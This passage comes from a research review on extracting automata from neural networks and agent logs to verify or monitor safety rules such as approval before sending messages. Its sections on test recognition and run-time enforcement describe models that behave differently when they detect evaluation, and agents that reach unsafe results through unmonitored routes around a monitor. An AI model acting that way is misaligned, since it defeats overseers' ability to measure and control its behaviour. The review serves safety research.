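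A timeout alone does not show that the network learned the wrong rule, since extraction would also time out on a perfect bracket network or a perfect model of Manhattan. A failure to find clusters does not show that the network lacks a finite set of states, because the states may be spread across layers or outnumber the clusters. If the network outputs probabilities, one should first compare its predictions with the best possible ones and with those of a model that ignores the history. If it predicts no better than the model that ignores the history, it may not have learned any states to extract. If it is clearly better than that model and close to optimal, the lack of a small automaton is not a defect.

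An extraction that fails to describe the whole network also doesn't settle whether the network obeys a particular rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues, for example, found violations in their contact-tracing networks using hypotheses with only two states.

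## Could extraction give guarantees on narrow safety-relevant behaviour?

Proving everything about a large network is infeasible, but a developer may care about only one rule, such as the office assistant's rule that it must get approval before sending messages. Extraction has the best chance of proving that the network follows such a rule if the alphabet is small and an automaton can express the rule. The rule "No message misleads its reader" is unsuitable because no short list of named actions shows whether a message is misleading.

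The translation from raw events to symbols also has to be accurate, because any proof about the logs depends on it. If the assistant copies a private file into a public folder and the logging software records this as a neutral action, the resulting log, r n, obeys the rule even though the file has leaked.

Finally, a property proved of the automaton has to be shown to carry over to the network. Comparing the two on a random sample of the inputs that the network will receive in use gives a statistical guarantee, while building the automaton as a sound abstraction of the network gives a guarantee that covers every input.

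Small control networks come closer to meeting these conditions than language-model agents do. A network that reads only symbols always gives the same answer to the same string. An agent reads files, web pages and messages, and its log of named actions only summarises what it did. Two runs can both begin with r n and then continue differently because the files contained different text. An automaton built from such logs describes the agent together with its tasks, tools and users, so a change in any of these can make the automaton wrong.

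### Machines from game-playing networks

A *control policy* chooses an action at each step based on what it observes. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extracted automata from recurrent policies for six Atari games. Game screens are too varied to serve as the automaton's alphabet, so the method has to create one.

It uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. One compresses the policy's memory vector, and the other compresses the features the policy computes from the screen. Each unit of the compressed code can only be −1, 0 or 1. With both autoencoders inserted, everything the policy remembers or observes has to pass through these codes, which makes the policy a finite machine. If its score drops, Koul and colleagues train the modified policy further to imitate the original. They then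 run it, record which memory code follows which, and minimise the resulting table. This gives a Moore machine in which each state is labelled with an action.

On three artificial tasks with known solutions, the method recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 settings. The Atari results below cover four code sizes per game:

| Game | Original policy's score | Modified policy's score | States after minimisation |
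|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 or 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 or 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97 to 100 | 13 or 14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377 to 423 | 8 to 11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040 to 1,430 | 6 to 12 |

Some of the machines were simple enough to explain the policy. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine ignores the screen and plays an opening sequence followed by a repeating loop. This behaviour is hard to recognise from watching the game. In the Pong machine, the current screen alone determines the action.

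The Breakout machine shows how extraction can miss a rare but critical step. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The modified policy never does this, and the game times out. The autoencoders reconstructed this part of the game poorly because it is rare. The two policies could agree on almost every screen and still differ on this one, where failing to press the button roughly halves the score. Extraction could just as easily get a safety rule wrong if the rule concerned a step this rare.

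### What minimisation can invent

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied the method to seven Atari games and three control tasks. They studied the machines before minimisation, because minimisation had merged screens that looked completely different to a person. They looked for decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. They then removed all but one branch at each decision point to test whether the choice mattered.

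In all seven Atari games, the pruned machine did not use the screen at all and scored at least as well as before. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions gives the same result every time from the same starting position. Earlier researchers had mapped the parts of the screen that most influenced a policy's actions. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a person's intuition about the role of these parts can be highly misleading.

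One machine extracted from a Pong policy had 383 states and no decision points, so it played a fixed sequence of actions without responding to the screen. The minimised version had three states, all of them decision points, so it responded constantly. Both scored a perfect 21, but their descriptions of the policy conflict on whether it responds to the screen.

Gaps in the table probably explain this. It contained only the combinations of state and observation that came up during play, and a complete table for this machine would need 141,327 entries. The researchers used a minimisation algorithm for incomplete tables, which can fill the gaps in whatever way makes the machine smallest. Checking the small machine against a safety rule would then include these invented entries as if they came from the policy.

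The invented entries may have lowered scores in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. After minimisation, one machine's score fell from 180 to 165 and another's from 205 to 147. Minimisation should not change behaviour in situations the table covers, so the drops suggest that the minimised machines encountered situations it did not cover, although chance may explain part of the difference. Danesh and colleagues also found that their analysis became less useful as problems became more random.

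### Verifying the machine and discarding the network

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) use a modified version of the same extraction method to obtain a policy they can verify. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an environment whose state the policy cannot observe directly. For example, a delivery robot may have its sensor readings but not its exact location. The requirement on the policy is a temporal logic statement with a bound on its probability. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences. The requirement might be that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its charger without entering the stairwell.

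*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the approach as a loop:

1. Train a recurrent network and extract a finite-state controller from it.
2. Combine the controller with the model of the environment and check the requirement.
3. If the check fails, refine the controller or generate more training data for the network, then repeat.

The second step works like checking a probabilistic DFA against a requirement automaton, with one equation for each reachable pair of controller and environment states. Carr and colleagues report that their approach outperformed traditional policy synthesis methods by three orders of magnitude and stayed within 2% of the best benchmark values.

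The resulting proof applies to the controller, so developers who deploy the controller and discard the network don't need the two to agree. A controller that copies the network poorly but passes the check still meets the requirement. The proof does depend on the model of the environment being right. If the real robot's wheels slip more often than the model predicts, the true probability of success may be below 0.99. The approach also requires a small controller that performs well enough to use, and the Breakout machine would have been a poor replacement for its network.

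### Automata from agents' logs

Cho and colleagues built automata from the logs of language-model agents in twelve public data sets, which cover coding, web browsing, customer service and other work. Each data set contains 184 to 8,337 logs. Rules turn each message into one of 6 to 42 symbols, usually based on the tool the agent called or the type of message.

The method puts all the logs into a prefix tree, then merges all states reached by the same action. The automaton therefore has one state for each symbol plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43 states. This small size follows from the method and would be the same however complicated the agent was. The finding is that such small automata can follow nearly every step of logs that were not used to build them.

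Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict which runs would fail. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their results ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with 0.89 on ATBench, the only data set with safety labels. The predictor used the length of messages and the rate of errors in each state, as well as how surprising the sequence of actions was. Replay fitness, the share of steps for which the automaton has a move, scored only about 0.5, because failed runs mostly follow the same moves as successful ones.

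A simple monitor for coding agents raised an alarm, on average, 32% of the way through a run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. But 84% of the runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914.

For each of three customer-service data sets, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the logs of four language models. Each automaton could follow all four models' logs perfectly, but building an automaton from one model's logs and replaying another's is a better test of whether the models behave alike. In that test, average fitness was between 0.962 and 0.990, so the models share most of their moves. This suggests that the automaton describes the tools and prompts more than the model. For example, a tool's reply follows a tool call whichever model made the call.

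Two models with the same automaton may still differ greatly in safety. If one sends a message without approval in one run out of ten and the other in one out of 10,000, automata extracted from enough logs would contain the same set of moves for both.

### Why these automata give no guarantee

Suppose that the office assistant's logs include several copies of r n a s and several of n s, all of which obey the approval rule. In the first sequence n follows r, and in the second s follows n. All histories that end in n share one state in the automaton, so it also accepts r n s, which breaks the rule but appears in none of the logs. A search for violations would report r n s whether or not the assistant ever broke the rule.

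Attaching the requirement automaton's state to each symbol would remove the false alarm, because a neutral action while approval is outstanding would then be a different symbol from an ordinary neutral action. But the extracted automaton would contain a violation only if one of the logs did, and checking the logs one by one would give the same answer.

The method can also leave out violations that occurred, because it drops any move that appears only once in all the logs, unless that move is the only one out of its state. If the assistant sent a message straight after reading a file in only one of thousands of logs, the automaton would probably not contain that move.

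Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the number of logs needed to observe every move. If there are r possible moves, each occurring in at least a fraction p of runs, then

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

logs are enough to observe them all with confidence 1 − δ. For the coding agent SWE-agent, r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 give about 693 logs. The calculation assumes independent logs and covers only moves that occur in at least 1% of runs. It also ignores the rule about dropping moves seen only once. Observing each move in at least two logs takes about 920.

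A violation that occurs in one run in 10,000 would appear in a sample of 693 logs about 7% of the time. It would appear in at least two of the logs, and so pass the filter, only about 0.2% of the time.

### ATLAS and ProbGuard

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia, a state-merging algorithm that keeps states separate when their observed futures differ enough, so a state can reflect more than the last action. In principle, this can distinguish a neutral action after reading a file from a neutral action after getting approval, if the logs contain enough examples of both.

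They applied it to an agent that tries to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. A language model created categories for the agent's commands and their results, then assigned every step to a category. Alergia turned the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. On one machine, the chain showed that after discovering an exploitable permission, the agent took control immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further first.

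All 20 runs on that machine eventually succeeded, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The labels are also a weak point, because the language model that ran the attacks also assigned the labels. If it labelled a harmful command as exploration, the harm would not show up in the chain.

The chains did contain useful information. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide a smaller model one step at a time, its success rate rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. They leave formal verification of the chains to future work.

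Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, also learn a Markov chain, but experts choose the conditions that define its states. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. While the robot works, a program calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

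The three approaches make different choices:

| | Cho and colleagues | ATLAS | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the symbols | Rules based on message types and tool names | A language model | Conditions written by experts |
| What a state records | The last action | History that affects observed futures | Which conditions hold now |
| Logs used | 184 to 8,337 per data set | 20 per machine | 30 per task or scenario |
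| Rare moves | Usually dropped if seen once | Kept if seen | Given some probability even if never seen |

ProbGuard's treatment of rare moves is the most cautious. In its household experiments, it adds one to the count of every move that the experts consider possible. If the robot has left a state 20 times and four moves are possible, a dangerous move that has never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%.

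This caution reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Without monitoring, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. The strictest monitor stopped the agent whenever the estimated probability of staying safe was below 0.9. This reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. When the agent was instead warned and allowed to choose again, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of tasks and completed 47.7%.

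In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but only with a threshold that also triggered an alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, it warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee, but the experiments did not use enough data for it to apply. Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 logs for an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A weaker guarantee for driving needs 185 to 1,016 logs. They deliberately used 30, to test whether the monitor is useful with limited data. Even with enough logs, an estimated risk of 5% could mean a true risk of 15%. The guarantee also assumes that the current conditions contain everything relevant to the future. If the experts forget to include whether the pan is empty, more logs will not correct the mistake.

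On five data sets, Cho and colleagues' predictor averaged 0.82, and their own version of ProbGuard averaged 0.64. They had no expert conditions for these data sets, so they used the agent's actions as states. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well ProbGuard works when experts choose the states, as Wang and Wei intended.

### The case for verified AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI more capable than people, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. In their plan, a neural network would learn a task, automated tools would extract what it had learned as ordinary code, and AI would search for a proof that the code meets its specification. The plan therefore requires no proofs about the network itself. People would not have to trust the AI that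 found the proof, because a much simpler program could check it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Carr and colleagues' controllers fit this framework on a small scale, with the POMDP as the world model and a temporal-logic formula as the specification.

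From this point of view, an extracted program can be useful even if it differs from its network. Anyone who needs binary addition, for example, can use Michaud and colleagues' verified program instead of the network.

Critics doubt that such proofs can cover the harms that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification gives guarantees about systems of symbols, but that the physical world has no complete set of rules from which to prove comparable guarantees. On this argument, even a perfect proof about the office assistant's logs would not show whether the assistant's messages harmed anyone.

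Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, support formal methods, but their survey of 38 studies contains evidence for the critics' case. They consider specification the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation would create false confidence. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

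Critics and supporters disagree less about narrow tasks than they appear to. A critic could accept a verified controller for a device with well-understood physics, and a supporter would agree that its guarantee is only as good as the model of the device. They disagree mainly about whether the approach can scale to large networks. The automata and programs that researchers have verified so far come from small networks, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model. If no suitable program exists, making proofs easier would not solve this problem.

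### Models that recognise tests

A statistical guarantee assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. A model that can distinguish test inputs from real ones can behave differently in tests. Suppose the office assistant breaks the approval rule in 1% of real runs but never in tests, because it recognises them. It would pass 15,200 test runs without a violation, which would normally bound the failure rate at 0.05% with very high confidence. That bound would hold for tests, but the failure rate in real use would be 20 times as high as the bound.

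More tests of the same kind would not help. If the assistant recognised 90% of them, the measured failure rate would still settle at 0.1%. An automaton extracted from these tests would mostly describe how the assistant behaves when it recognises a test.

This concern applies to current models. In November 2026, OpenAI released the language model GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This does not prove that the model behaves worse in use, but it weakens the assumption behind the guarantee.

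An agent could find extraction by questioning especially easy to recognise, because L* builds its queries by systematically joining prefixes and suffixes, and the results may look like nothing a user would write. Logs from real use avoid this problem, although the agent may still behave differently when it detects that someone is recording it. A sound abstraction also avoids the problem, because its proof is based on the network's weights and covers both test and real inputs.

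A narrow input also helps. If a network reads only the four symbols of the office example and keeps no memory between logs, it cannot treat r a s differently in a test and in use, because the input is the same both times. A language-model agent reads the full text of its instructions and files, which gives it many more clues about whether it is being tested.

### Enforcing the rule at run time

We can guarantee the approval rule without knowing anything about the network by having a separate program run the requirement automaton alongside the assistant. The program updates the automaton's state after every action and blocks any message the assistant proposes to send while the state is *holding*. Schneider intended such automata for this use. It works for any network, including one that recognises when it is being tested, provided that every message passes through the program and every action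 gets the right symbol.

The program can block only what it observes. If the assistant can reach a messaging service through a web browser that the program does not monitor, the rule offers no protection. Blocking also works only for rules that forbid something. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check each call that an agent proposes against the log so far, and they point out that some rules cannot be decided this way. One example is "Every opened file must eventually be closed", because the agent could still close the file at any point before the run ends.

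They tested two forms of enforcement with seven language models. The milder one blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it exactly, so the agent could still break the rule. It improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two of the stronger ones. The stricter one ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and it gave the worst results for four of the seven models because they had no chance to recover. The scores also count whether the agent completed the required steps, so a run that ends early can score badly even if the agent carried out no forbidden action.

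Agents may also find another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

Extraction could help with problems that enforcement doesn't solve, because an extracted automaton can suggest what to test before deployment. The automaton that wrongly accepts r n s is not proof of a violation, but it gives the developer a reason to test runs in which the assistant reads a private file, does something neutral and then has a reason to send a message. A false alarm uses only a few test runs, and the developer can fix a real violation before the monitor has to block it.

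For rules that something must eventually happen, a Markov chain can estimate how often runs end without it happening, and can reveal loops in which the agent gets stuck. ProbGuard can also warn of a problem while there is still time to change course. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest comparing the automata of successive versions of an agent, which could show a new pattern of behaviour after an update. These uses don't need an exact automaton, because a person or a monitor can check each result.

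An extracted machine gives a guarantee of its own mainly when it can replace the network, as in Carr and colleagues' work. For a rule as simple as the office assistant's, people can write the three-state automaton by hand. Extraction is more useful when the network has learned a good policy that nobody knows how to write down but that is small enough to verify.
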